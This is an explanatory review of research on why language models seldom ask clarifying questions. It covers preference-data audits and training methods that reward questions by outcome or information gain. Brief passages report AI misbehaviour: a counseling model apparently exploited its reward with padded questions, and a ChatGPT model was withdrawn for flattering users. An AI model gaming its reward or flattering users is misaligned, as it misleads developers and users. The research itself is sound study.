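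Llama 7B models that other researchers had tuned on human feedback showed a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning with a reward model lowered the frequency of grounding acts by 7.0% on average and agreement with people by 39.0%. DPO lowered them by 12.1% and 42.5%.

Prompting didn't fix the timing either. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, its share of follow-up questions in emotional support rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human level. Clarifications rose from zero to 1.2%, but their timing matched that of human clarifications no better than chance.

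### Real conversations

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of people using real assistants, taken from WildChat and Bing Chat. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to label the turns in these logs and in MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant.

| | WildChat and Bing Chat (model as assistant) | MultiWOZ (person as assistant) |
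|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Users' follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant's turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

According to the paper's summary, models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but this compares assistants with users, who have different roles. Human assistants clarified just as rarely as models did, though on narrower tasks such as booking a hotel. The larger differences are in the last two rows. The models tended to write a long reply covering several possibilities where a person might ask what the user wants next.

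Users corrected or restated an earlier request in 12% of their turns in WildChat and 8% in Bing Chat. When they had also done so in their previous turn, the rates rose to 30% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues interpret this as early failures leading to later ones, but it may also be that some requests are hard throughout.

The researchers then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict, from the message alone, whether the user would then correct the assistant, clarify something, ask for more or do none of these. In the first three cases, the assistant should ask a question. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded correctly to 96% of the messages that needed no question and to 2% of the others. Most of the messages needed a question, so the models' overall accuracy averaged 23%, about what a model would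 score if it never asked one.

Some of the labels are doubtful, however. In one message, the user asks for a prediction of a football match but can't supply the current information the model lacks. In another, the user asks what causes tailbone pain, and a list of causes answers that quite well. The prediction model was also only modestly better than chance on ordinary conversations, although the researchers built the test from the messages it had predicted correctly and most confidently.

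Adding an instruction to ask, only when the prediction model called for one, raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 54%, more than twice that average. This method had an advantage because a similar prediction model had selected the test questions. Still, the result shows that Llama could ask when it didn't have to decide whether to.

These logs and models are old now. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), a paper on recommendations, still describes clarifying behavior as scarce in practice, but this is a remark in its literature review, not a new measurement.

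### Auditing preference data

If preference tuning discourages questions, preferred replies should contain them less often than rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a judge model supplied the preferences. 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

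These totals don't show how often a reply with a question beats one without, because we don't know how many pairs have a question in both replies. If no pairs do, the reply with the question wins 13.8 / (13.8 + 18.4) ≈ 43% of the time. If 10% of all pairs do, subtracting them from both totals gives 3.8 / (3.8 + 8.4) ≈ 31%.

A better audit uses only the pairs in which exactly one reply asks the user a genuine question. Suppose there are 2,000 such pairs and the reply with the question wins 600 of them, or 30%, with a 95% interval of about 2 percentage points either way. A Bradley-Terry reward model that learned only from this difference would score the reply with the question ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 points lower.

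The 30% doesn't show that raters dislike questions as such. The pairs might break down like this:

| Request | Pairs | Reply with the question wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,600 | 400 | 25% |
| Ambiguous | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| All | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |

Here, raters mostly reject unnecessary questions. An auditor should therefore label whether each request needs clarification before seeing which reply won. The auditor can also separate replies that only ask from those that answer and then ask, and exclude closing offers such as "Would you like to know more?" If a weaker model asks more questions, its replies that ask will lose for reasons unrelated to asking.

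Length and layout are further confounds, since a clarifying question is usually short and has no headings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and judge models preferred the more structured reply 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) offers a way to separate such effects. It used GPT-4 to label 15,000 helpfulness comparisons for 24 features, then estimated how each feature affected the choice when the others were equal. The same analysis could include "asks a clarifying question" as a feature, but if questions are nearly always short in the data, no analysis can reliably separate the effect of asking from the effect of length.

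Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, have published a simpler audit of this kind. Their "strength" score works out as the number of pairs that the reply with more of a trait wins, minus the number it loses, divided by all pairs. If the 2,000 invented pairs came from a dataset of 10,000, the score would be (600 − 1,400) / 10,000 = −0.08. These are some of the scores for human preferences in three public datasets:

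| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Uses a more enthusiastic tone | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Compliments the user's question | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Is more verbose | +0.16 | +0.34 | +0.26 |
| Has more structured formatting | +0.17 | +0.23 | +0.09 |

The penalty for closing questions is small in Chatbot Arena and absent from the other two datasets. But a score near zero can reflect a strong preference if few pairs differ in whether they end with a question. If only a tenth of the Chatbot Arena pairs differed, −0.03 would mean that replies with a closing question won 35% of them. PRISM consists of conversations about values and controversial subjects, in which people may be happier to receive a question. The trait covers closing offers as well as useful questions, so we can't tell from the table how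 raters treat "Oregon or Maine?"

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* used software to find the features that predict raters' choices in six datasets. The preferences it found include a dislike of uncertainty and follow-up questions. A more recent paper on the method, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the preferences raters express from those a dataset can measure. This matters for questions because a rater can't favor a reply that asks one if neither reply does. An auditor should therefore report how many ambiguous requests have exactly one reply that asks a question, and how often that reply wins.

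### What a single comparison misses

Raters usually compare single replies. Shaikh and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that people can readily agree on whether one reply is accurate, relevant and clear, which favors replies that respond to the request immediately. A rater can judge "I love a time-zone puzzle!" or "9:00" from the reply alone, but the benefit of "Oregon or Maine?" comes in the assistant's next message, which the rater doesn't see. A rater who hasn't thought of Maine will see a complete answer beside a reply with no answer.

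Comparisons can also undervalue questions when raters know what they want. Suppose each rater wrote the Portland request, 70% of them mean Oregon, and asking again subtracts 0.1. The raters who mean Oregon prefer the answer "9:00" because it saves them a turn, and those who mean Maine prefer the question. The question therefore wins 30% of the comparisons, as in the invented audit.

Yet the question is the better policy. It is worth 0.1 less than the guess to 70% of the raters and 0.9 more to the other 30%, so its average advantage is

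0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.20,

which is the value of information from the original example. The comparisons record which reply won but not by how much, so a reward model trained on them learns that the question is worse.

Letting raters see one more turn would help the raters who hadn't thought of Maine. It wouldn't solve the second problem, because someone who meant Oregon would still slightly prefer the immediate answer. The training data would also need to record how much better one reply was than the other, or score each reply by how well it serves users who mean different things.

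### Do raters reward sounding interested?

Raters can judge an expression of interest immediately, so preference tuning could easily encourage it. Direct evidence for this is thin, since none of the available audits isolates phrases such as "I'm intrigued". The closest things they measure are enthusiasm and positive emotion.

The enthusiasm scores from Findeis and colleagues are positive in all three datasets but much smaller than the verbosity scores. Enthusiastic replies may also be longer, and the researchers warn that their scores show correlation, not causation. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found slightly more joy and love in the preferred replies of HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), the feature that most strongly predicted approval in a dataset built from Reddit votes was "conveys surprise or unexpectedness", which could describe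 a funny story as well as an interested reply.

Judge models may have a similar bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a preference for emotional wording among their known faults. A more specific hint comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which describes a system that adds penalties during training when a model starts to exploit its reward. For counseling replies, one penalty targets questions padded with phrases such as "I'm curious to understand that a bit better with you", and another targets replies that ask several questions at once. The counseling model presumably started writing this way because the reward model scored it well, but the padding may have earned the reward by making replies longer rather than through the phrasing itself.

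In April 2025, Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two replies, tested an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Findeis and colleagues found this version more enthusiastic than the public one in at least 95% of the pairs they compared. It was also more verbose and used more bold text and emphasis, so we can't tell from its votes what enthusiasm contributed.

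An evaluator could test this directly by adding either "What a fascinating problem!" or a neutral sentence of the same length to a plain answer and having raters compare the two versions. Repeating the test with the question "Oregon or Maine?" in place of the answer would show whether expressed interest also makes a question more acceptable.

### What developers ask for

A developer can want a curious assistant without wanting one that asks more questions. Anthropic named curiosity as a trait for Claude 3, but that doesn't settle whether the assistant should ask which Portland the user means. For that, a developer needs a rule that covers how likely and how serious a mistake must be before the assistant asks, whether it can look up the answer first, and what it should do when the user is away.

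Developers are more likely to notice problems with tone than missing questions. Findeis and colleagues cite two accounts from OpenAI, one of models that kept mentioning goblins because of flawed personality training, and one of a ChatGPT model that the company withdrew because it flattered users too much. Both faults are visible in single replies. But "9:00" looks like a good reply to anyone who doesn't know that the office is in Maine, so the missing question is harder to spot.

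Training can produce more questions of some kind. Compared with GPT-4o on the same 500 prompts, GPT-5-Chat scored +0.46 for ending with a follow-up question, Claude Opus 4.7 +0.23, GPT-5.3-Chat +0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro −0.10. The effects in public preference data are tiny and go in both directions, so they don't explain differences this large. Each developer's own data and instructions probably do. Many of these questions may be closing offers, however.

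Instructions that the user never sees can also make an assistant ask fewer questions. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) studied Bing Chat logs without access to the assistant's instructions. If those instructions told it to answer promptly, the logs reflect a product decision as well as the model's training.

### Finding the cause of a low ask rate

An evaluator who finds that a model rarely asks can check the possible causes one at a time:

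| Possible cause | What to do | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning | Test versions saved before and after it on the same requests | The ask rate on ambiguous requests falls after tuning |
| The reward model | Have it score a guess and a question for each ambiguous request | It favors the guess even when a mistake would be serious |
| Hidden instructions | Repeat the test without the product's instructions | The ask rate rises |
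| Good guesses | Compare the model's answers with what users meant | Most guesses are right and mistakes are cheap to correct |
| Tests that score only answers | Repeat them with a simulated user who replies to questions | A version that asks does better than one that guesses |
| Failure to notice the gap | Tell the model to ask only when it needs to | It asks about clear requests as often as ambiguous ones |

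The strongest alternative to the training explanation is that models answer because their guesses are usually right. With the Portland payoffs, a model should answer whenever it has at least a 90% chance of being right. If users corrected every mistake, the correction rates of 12% in WildChat and 8% in Bing Chat would put the assistants' success rates close to that threshold. Users don't correct every mistake, so the true success rates are probably lower. The averages also combine many requests that need no question with a few that badly need one. Even so, not every unasked question in those logs is a fault.

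Questions also take up users' time, and participants in the study by Borah and colleagues generally preferred direct answers. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) accounts for this by deducting points for extra turns. K2-Think V2 had a relatively high success rate, but its overall score was strongly negative because its conversations were too long. A developer who looked only at success would miss this problem. Scoring only the first reply has the opposite flaw, because every question gets a zero.

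*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) warns that a fixed penalty for irrelevant questions would push models towards making assumptions. It instead divides the penalty by κ, a number between 2 and 3, once for each relevant preference the user hasn't yet revealed. If κ is 2 and three preferences are missing, the penalty for an irrelevant question is an eighth of the full amount. Once the user has revealed all three, the full penalty applies. This makes sense for opening questions, when the model has little information, although a user may find an irrelevant question just as annoying at the start as later on.

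Whether a model can tell what is missing seems to depend on the model. GPT-4.1 almost never asked about ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test, yet in *One More Turn, Less Regret* only Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than GPT-4.1 at choosing when to ask and when to answer. The tests use different questions, but the contrast suggests that GPT-4.1's low ask rate came more from habit than from a lack of ability. Other models seem to lack the ability. When Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini some examples and had it predict from an opening message whether the user would later need to correct or clarify something, it did no better than chance. That task is harder than spotting an ambiguous word, because the model had to predict what the user would do next without seeing the assistant's reply.

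The habit of answering may also start before preference tuning. Shaikh and colleagues cite research suggesting that models tend to follow instructions even without being trained to, probably because their training text contains so many instructional articles. If a model already answers every ambiguous request before preference tuning, removing the penalty on questions won't be enough. The developer will also have to add examples in which asking leads to a better result.

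## Rewarding questions by how the conversation turns out

A rater who compares single replies sees the question "Oregon or Maine?" but not the correct time the assistant gives once the user answers. One remedy is to continue the conversation and judge the question by the final answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* and called it *double-turn preferences*. Their example is "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 answered with soccer players and Gemini with an American football quarterback, and neither asked which sport the user meant.

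The researchers rank possible replies to a request like this by collecting the answers that different annotators gave and creating one simulated user per answer. Their models write six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replies to each question (for example, "American football") in line with its assigned answer, and another model then gives a final answer. A clarifying question's score is the share of simulated users whose final answer matches their assigned one, and a direct answer's score is the share whose assigned answer it matches. If the scores are equal, the direct answer ranks higher because it saves a turn.

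These rankings supply the preferred and rejected replies for DPO. The same training method made Mistral ask at worse moments in the experiment by Shaikh and colleagues, but the preferred replies were different there.

### How much disagreement justifies a question

Suppose three users send the same request, the direct answer is A, and the clarifying question would lead all three to the answer they want. Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison in words as a vote, in which the reply that most users prefer wins. If a user would be satisfied either way, the tie rule gives that vote to the direct answer. But their formula compares average success and applies the tie rule only to the totals. The two versions can disagree:

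| What the three users want | Votes for the direct answer and the question | Winner by votes | Success of the direct answer and the question | Winner by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 and 2 | Question | 1/3 and 3/3 | Question |
| A, A and B | 2 and 1 | Direct answer | 2/3 and 3/3 | Question |
| A, A and A | 3 and 0 | Direct answer | 3/3 and 3/3 | Direct answer |

The rule therefore determines how much disagreement justifies a question. Under voting, the direct answer has to fail more than half the users, while under averaging it only has to fail one, provided that the question works for everyone.

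Neither threshold matches the one implied by the value of information. With the Portland payoffs, an assistant should ask when its guess would fail more than 10% of users. If 70% mean Oregon, the guess would fail 30%, yet voting favors it, as do comparisons by individual raters. Averaging would favor the question even if only one user in a hundred meant Maine. Subtracting the burden of a question from its average before comparing would fix both problems.

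The formula also does not account for how common each reading is, because one simulated user represents everyone who wants the same answer.

The tie rule helps when a model can't use the reply to its question. If a question leads to the right answer for only one of the three users, it ties with a direct answer that satisfies one user, and the rule favors the direct answer. This should discourage the kind of question that, according to Baan and colleagues' accuracy figures, would gain Qwen3 8B almost nothing.

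### Better questions, but weak decisions about when to ask

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on AmbigQA. The scores below are F1, which here measures how well the final answers match the ones that the simulated users wanted:

| Training | Assistant turns | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, with questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
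| Always asks, with questions ranked by final answers | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask | 1.56–1.61 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The two middle rows are the best evidence for the method because they differ only in how the same candidate questions were ranked. The gain of 4.4 to 5.6 points therefore came from judging questions by their results.

The models that chose whether to ask did much worse. Their choices agreed with the human labels of ambiguity about 54% of the time, compared with 51–52% for random choices with the same ask rate. A separate classifier agreed with the labels more often for Llama 2 (59%) and Gemma (57%). The trained models were somewhat better at recognizing when a direct answer would be enough, beating random choice by 4 to 7 percentage points.

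Choosing at random between the two specialized models would have worked better than training one model to decide when to ask. For Llama 2, randomly sending 56% of requests to the model that always asks and the rest to the one that always answers would give an expected F1 of 21.1 + 0.56 × 11.7 ≈ 27.7, compared with 24.3 for the model that chose for itself, with the same number of turns. Random choice also comes out ahead for Llama 3 and Gemma, so training one model to do both apparently lowered F1 by more than its choices about when to ask raised it.

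The training data may explain part of this. Only about 10% of the training questions had more than one annotated answer. The others each had a single simulated user, and a clarifying question was preferred whenever the direct answer was wrong and the user's reply helped the model find the right one. Most of the training therefore taught the models to ask when they would otherwise be wrong, whether or not the request was ambiguous.

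That would also explain why always asking raised Llama 2's F1 even on *unambiguous* questions, from 25.4 to 38.3. The researchers count this as a further benefit of clarifying, but it probably depends on simulated users who already know the answer. In one training example, the user asks "who won the red army or the white army", and the model asks whether they mean the Russian Civil War or a specific battle. The simulated user assigned the answer "the Red Army" chooses the war, while the one assigned "the white army" chooses a battle. A real person who asks who won can't give such a hint. The researchers filtered out test replies that contained the answer itself, but hints would pass the filter.

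### Looking several turns ahead

Some questions pay off only after several turns, as when a user and an assistant write an article together. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating several ways the conversation could continue. The simulated user has a hidden goal, such as a finished article. The reward is the average, over these continuations, of

task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement score

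The token count represents how much the user has to read and write, λ sets its weight, and a judge model scores engagement. Wu and colleagues recommend looking two turns ahead as a compromise between the quality of results and the amount of computation.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also converts everything to lowercase and removes common words, which the user doesn't want. The other asks about such choices first. A judge of helpfulness preferred the first reply. Both replies got a task score of zero, because the first contained wrong code and the second contained none. The second reply scored much higher only when the simulation included the later turns, in which the user's answer led to correct code.

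The training improved Llama 3.1 8B's task performance by a relative 18.5% over the best baselines. With only a prompt to ask questions, the model had 12.5% accuracy on hard math problems and an 11% success rate on coding problems. One version of the training raised these figures to 16.5% and 13%.

Wu and colleagues also tested the assistant with people, which few of these studies do. In their study, 201 participants each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and participants spent 10.4% less time. But everyone had to take at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether a good question lets people finish in fewer turns. One participant complained that the assistant "asked me to repeat information I had already given it."

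A separate test shows over-asking more clearly. The researchers took the version trained on coding and gave it ambiguous and clear questions about short texts:

| Model | Asks on ambiguous questions | Asks on clear questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 16.3% | 9.6% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 52.8% | 27.7% | 1.9 |

Wu and colleagues describe the trained model's accuracy on clear questions as high, but its rate of unnecessary questions nearly tripled. The ratio of needed to unnecessary questions barely changed, so training mostly made the model ask more often rather than more selectively. If each needed question gains 0.2 and each unnecessary one loses 0.1, as in the Portland example, the trained model still does better than the original when at least a fifth of requests are ambiguous.

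The reward may have contributed to the over-asking. A judge can rate a question as engaging even if the answer changes nothing, and the token penalty for a short question is small.

### Scoring the question and testing the result

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) used the outcome of the conversation to test the model but not to reward it. Their reward has two parts. The first is for format, and a reply earns it in full if it contains a marked passage of reasoning and a marked clarifying question. For the second, a judge model scores the question's relevance, clarity and usefulness. The researchers intend the format part to teach the model when to ask and the judge's score to teach it what to ask.

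The format part seems badly suited to that purpose, because a model that correctly decides not to ask a question can't earn the full reward. The researchers acknowledge that the reward doesn't explicitly penalize unnecessary questions, but they did remove conversations with repetitive questions from the 25,000 synthetic dialogues they used for training.

They then tested the model on booking tasks with a simulated customer:

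| Model | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Trained to imitate good dialogues | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| Trained with DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| Trained with SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 44.1% | 6.3 |

Completing more tasks in fewer turns is good evidence that many of the questions helped. But DPO did almost exactly as well using pairs of dialogues in which the preferred one included clarification and succeeded, while the rejected one left it out and failed. The special reward for questions therefore added little or nothing beyond what training on successful and failed dialogues achieved.

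The training and test tasks came from the same part of one dataset, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training dialogues, judged the questions and played the customer. The test has no set of clear requests, so it can't show whether the model also asks questions when it shouldn't. Acikgoz and colleagues treat the model's increasingly long questions as a sign of improvement. They also cite its later reasoning, in which it plans to confirm the user's travel plans "to avoid any mix-ups", but this is unnecessary if the user has already stated them.

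### Penalizing questions by the effort they take

A reward for task success alone gives a model no reason to limit the effort its questions demand of the user. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), Sun, Zhou and colleagues added penalties for questions that are hard to answer. They rewrote precise coding and research tasks as vague ones and gave the precise version to a simulated user. A question counts as low-effort if the precise version answers it. The agent loses 0.1 for a question that makes the user think and then say "I don't know", and 0.5 for one that would require the user to read code or documentation. If every question is low-effort, the agent earns a bonus of 0.05. The reward also covers users' preferences about how the agent communicates.

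The results on vague coding tasks, in which the agent had to find the functions that needed changing, show what the penalties did:

| Agent | Task score (F1) | Sessions that took little effort from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Reward for success only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Full reward | 56.3 | 75.6% |

The success-only agent did just as well on the task, but training made it no better at sparing the user effort. A version trained with the reward for following preferences but without the effort penalties asked more and more questions that the user couldn't easily answer. With the full reward, the number of such questions rose and then fell. The agent's ask rate rose from 50% to 100% on the vague coding tasks and stayed low on precise ones. Its success rate on a fuller version of the coding test, with precise requests, fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

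Sun and colleagues limit the total reward to between 0 and 1 before using it for training, so a failed attempt with several burdensome questions can score zero, the same as a failed attempt with none. The penalties for burdensome questions therefore matter mainly when the agent at least partly succeeds.

The researchers also recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the agent. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for GPT-5 and the untrained model. Participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases. They rated the agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. But some complained that it asked too many questions or generic ones, and that it went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. It also asked people more high-effort questions than the other agents did, although such questions had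 been very rare in simulation. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated user's poor estimates of human effort.

Another way to spare users from answering questions is to train the agent to find more information itself. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) pause a run, try eight different questions in the form of search queries, and continue each version to the end. Training then favors the question that led to all the necessary evidence soonest.

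The researchers later used the trained model as a customer service agent with a simulated customer. In one task, a customer wants to change the size of some boots but has only a name and ZIP code. Before training, the agent asked for an email address and order number sixteen times. After training, it used the name and ZIP code to find the account, then found the order and the right boots. Success on retail tasks more than doubled.

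Levy and colleagues report that training improved what the model asked more readily than its judgment of when to stop asking. Judging questions by their results can also produce choices that people wouldn't make. Two human raters agreed with the method about which of two questions was better 65% and 68% of the time, where chance is 50%, but they agreed with each other on only 68% of pairs.

### When a guess usually works

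Success rewards can also produce the opposite fault, where a model guesses when it should ask. If 95% of the simulated users in training mean Oregon, the model gets more reward for answering "9:00" than for asking, so training reinforces the guess. With the Portland payoffs, guessing is correct for those users. If only 70% of real users mean Oregon, guessing is a mistake, but the model still does it because it has learned to guess without learning to notice the other reading.

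A common training algorithm can teach the guess even when asking is better in the training data. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) runs the same task several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each run, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that half of the runs in a group guess Oregon and half ask:

| The user means | Reward for guessing | Reward for asking | Standard deviation | Training score for guessing | Training score for asking |
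|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | +1 | −1 |
| Maine | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −1 | +1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss of 0.1 count as much as the gain of 0.9. If 70% of users mean Oregon, 70% of the groups push the model towards guessing, which is the voting problem again. Real rewards also vary for other reasons, so the small loss counts for less. Leaving out the division would remove the distortion.

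Evidence that rewarding success causes guessing in practice is hard to find. When Sun and colleagues left out the effort penalties, their agent learned to ask more burdensome questions, not to stop asking. But guessing rarely worked on their tasks. When the agent couldn't ask questions, making the requests vague lowered its score from 64.5 to 44.1. They also count a session as high-effort if the agent answers a vague request wrongly without asking, so a bad guess lowers the agent's score for limiting user effort. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) pairs a reward for accuracy with one for abstaining, which could make models less likely to answer too early.

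A developer could also have simulated users make the same request but want different things, so that no single guess satisfies all of them. Zhang and colleagues do this for questions with several annotated answers. The developer would have to weight the users by how common each meaning is, or the model would learn to ask about meanings that almost nobody intends.

### Simulated users are too helpful

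All these methods depend on how a simulated user behaves. Most prompt a language model to play the user, and the resulting simulated user tends to be cooperative, well organized and sure of its goal. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of the same small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulator. One was a language model playing a role, and another was trained on messages that real users wrote in WildChat.

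In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-player won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The one trained with the more realistic simulator won 58%. Judge models' scores, out of 100, suggest why:

| Assistant | Tested with the role-player | Tested with the realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 |
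| Trained with the realistic simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-player. They differ only when tested with the simulator that withholds information and writes ambiguously, as real users do. Using a larger simulator produced a better assistant when the simulator was trained on real messages, but not when it was a role-playing model.

The study measured general preference on writing tasks, not whether the assistants asked good questions. It doesn't overturn the CollabLLM result, because Wu and colleagues used a role-player with a different model and reward and still found gains with people. But it weakens claims supported only by tests with a role-player. Sun and colleagues found similar task scores when they tested their agent with four other simulators, but all four were role-playing language models.

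Real users also leave things out when they reply. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, imitated this by replacing sentences in a simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]". The simulated user doesn't know which sentences were lost. An agent trained on complete replies saw its completion rate on booking tasks fall from 85.5% to 74.6% when 40% of sentences were masked.

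Training with masked replies didn't reliably help, and neither did a prompt warning the agent that replies might be incomplete. The warning made the agent ask five times as often after a masked reply but changed its success by less than two points. The agents couldn't identify which details were missing, and listed about half of the details they had already received as missing.

Bao and colleagues trace part of the problem to how training assigns credit. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same score, so a useful question and a pointless repeated search get equal credit if the task succeeds. In their method, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Training then compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. Suppose four booking conversations reach a point where only the date is missing. In two of them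 the agent asks for the date and succeeds, and in the other two it searches without the date and fails. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average is 0.5, so asking scores 0.5 above average and searching 0.5 below, regardless of what happened earlier.

With 40% of sentences masked, the method raised the smaller of two agents from 72.0% to 76.8% on booking tasks. The gain could be luck, since it is smaller than the 6.1-point spread between repeated runs of one setup, but the method also did better at lower levels of masking and with the larger agent, which makes luck less likely. The researchers haven't tested it with people, whose replies can fall short in ways other than missing a sentence.

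Newer work tries to improve the simulators. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) starts with a simulator trained on real conversations, then rewards it for natural wording and for sticking to its goal. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses a trained simulator's thoughts and reactions to write coaching notes on individual replies, which give the assistant more detailed feedback than a single score at the end. The simulated users in *DiscoverLLM* (2026) work out what they want during the conversation, as someone planning an article might, so the right answer need not exist before the assistant asks.

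## Rewarding questions by the information they gain

When a reward depends only on how a conversation turns out, a useful question and a pointless one can get the same credit. A second family of methods scores each question right after the user replies, based on how much the reply helps.

These methods need a *target*, a text that counts as correct in training, such as the right final answer or a description of what the user wants. A language model can calculate how probable it finds any given text, so the reward can compare the target's probability with and without the exchange:

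reward = log p(target | request, question, reply) − log p(target | request)

Say the Portland office is in Maine, so the target is "noon", and the assistant gives "noon" a probability of 0.2 before it asks anything. Here are three questions it might ask a simulated user:

| Question | Reply | Probability of "noon" afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is that Portland, Oregon, or Portland, Maine?" | "Maine" | 0.8 | 1.39 nats |
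| "Is the call at 17:00 London time?" | "Yes" | 0.2 | 0 |
| "What time should the Portland office join?" | "Noon" | 0.95 | 1.56 nats |

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and 1.39 nats is 2 bits. The first question leaves the probability at 0.8 because the assistant could still get the time difference wrong. The second gets no reward because the request already contained the answer. The third asks the user to do the task they wanted done, yet it gets the highest reward. A real user couldn't answer it, but a simulated user with access to the solution can, so these methods need some protection against leaked solutions.

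Bayes' rule shows what the reward measures. It gives the first probability in the formula as

p(target | request, question, reply) = p(reply | target, request, question) × p(target | request, question) / p(reply | request, question)

The assistant's question doesn't change where the office is, so p(target | request, question) equals p(target | request). Dividing by that and taking logarithms leaves

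reward = log [ p(reply | target, request, question) / p(reply | request, question) ]

The reward therefore depends on how much more likely the reply is from a user with this target than from users in general. In the original Portland example, everyone whose office is in Maine answers "Maine", but only 30% of all users do, so the reward is log₂ (1 / 0.3), the same 1.74 bits as before. If every user answers "the usual one", the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average reward over users and replies equals the question's expected information gain. A developer can then train a model to ask informative questions without listing every possible reading of every request.

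### Questions that make a good response more likely

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of this idea. It combined 550 everyday requests, such as "What type of wine goes best with steak?", with 110 invented personas. GPT-4 used each persona to write an ideal response for that person, which served as the target. Mixtral 8x7B, which also received the persona, played the user. The model in training, Mistral 7B, received only the request.

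For each request and persona, Mistral held ten conversations of up to three turns. The researchers kept the conversation that maximized

log p(ideal response | request, conversation)

as calculated by the original Mistral, and fine-tuned the model on its questions. They then repeated the process with the improved model. The formula has no second term because all ten conversations concern the same request and the same user, so subtracting log p(ideal response | request) would lower every score equally.

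Training on the questions alone made the model lose its ability to answer, and it kept asking questions. Adding GPT-4's ideal responses to the training data taught the model to make up facts about its users, because those responses mention facts about the persona that no question had uncovered. Adding the model's own final response to each conversation worked.

After two rounds, GPT-4 as judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original's in 72% of cases. Most of this improvement depended on the model also having learned to use the answers it received. When the original Mistral wrote both final responses, so that only the questions differed, the trained model's questions led to the preferred response 57% of the time after two rounds and 50% after three. With about 300 comparisons per figure, 57% is only slightly better than chance.

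The choice of target also affects which questions earn a reward. One persona is Zara, an astrophysicist who sails and exchanges letters with a stranger who sent her a message in a bottle. The ideal response to her gives advice on a job interview and compares unexpected interview questions to "the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A question that uncovered the letters would earn a reward because it would make that sentence more probable, even though the assistant doesn't need to know about them to give interview advice.

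*STaR-GATE* teaches a model what to ask but not when, because every conversation it learns from contains at least one question.

### Learning what kind of user it is

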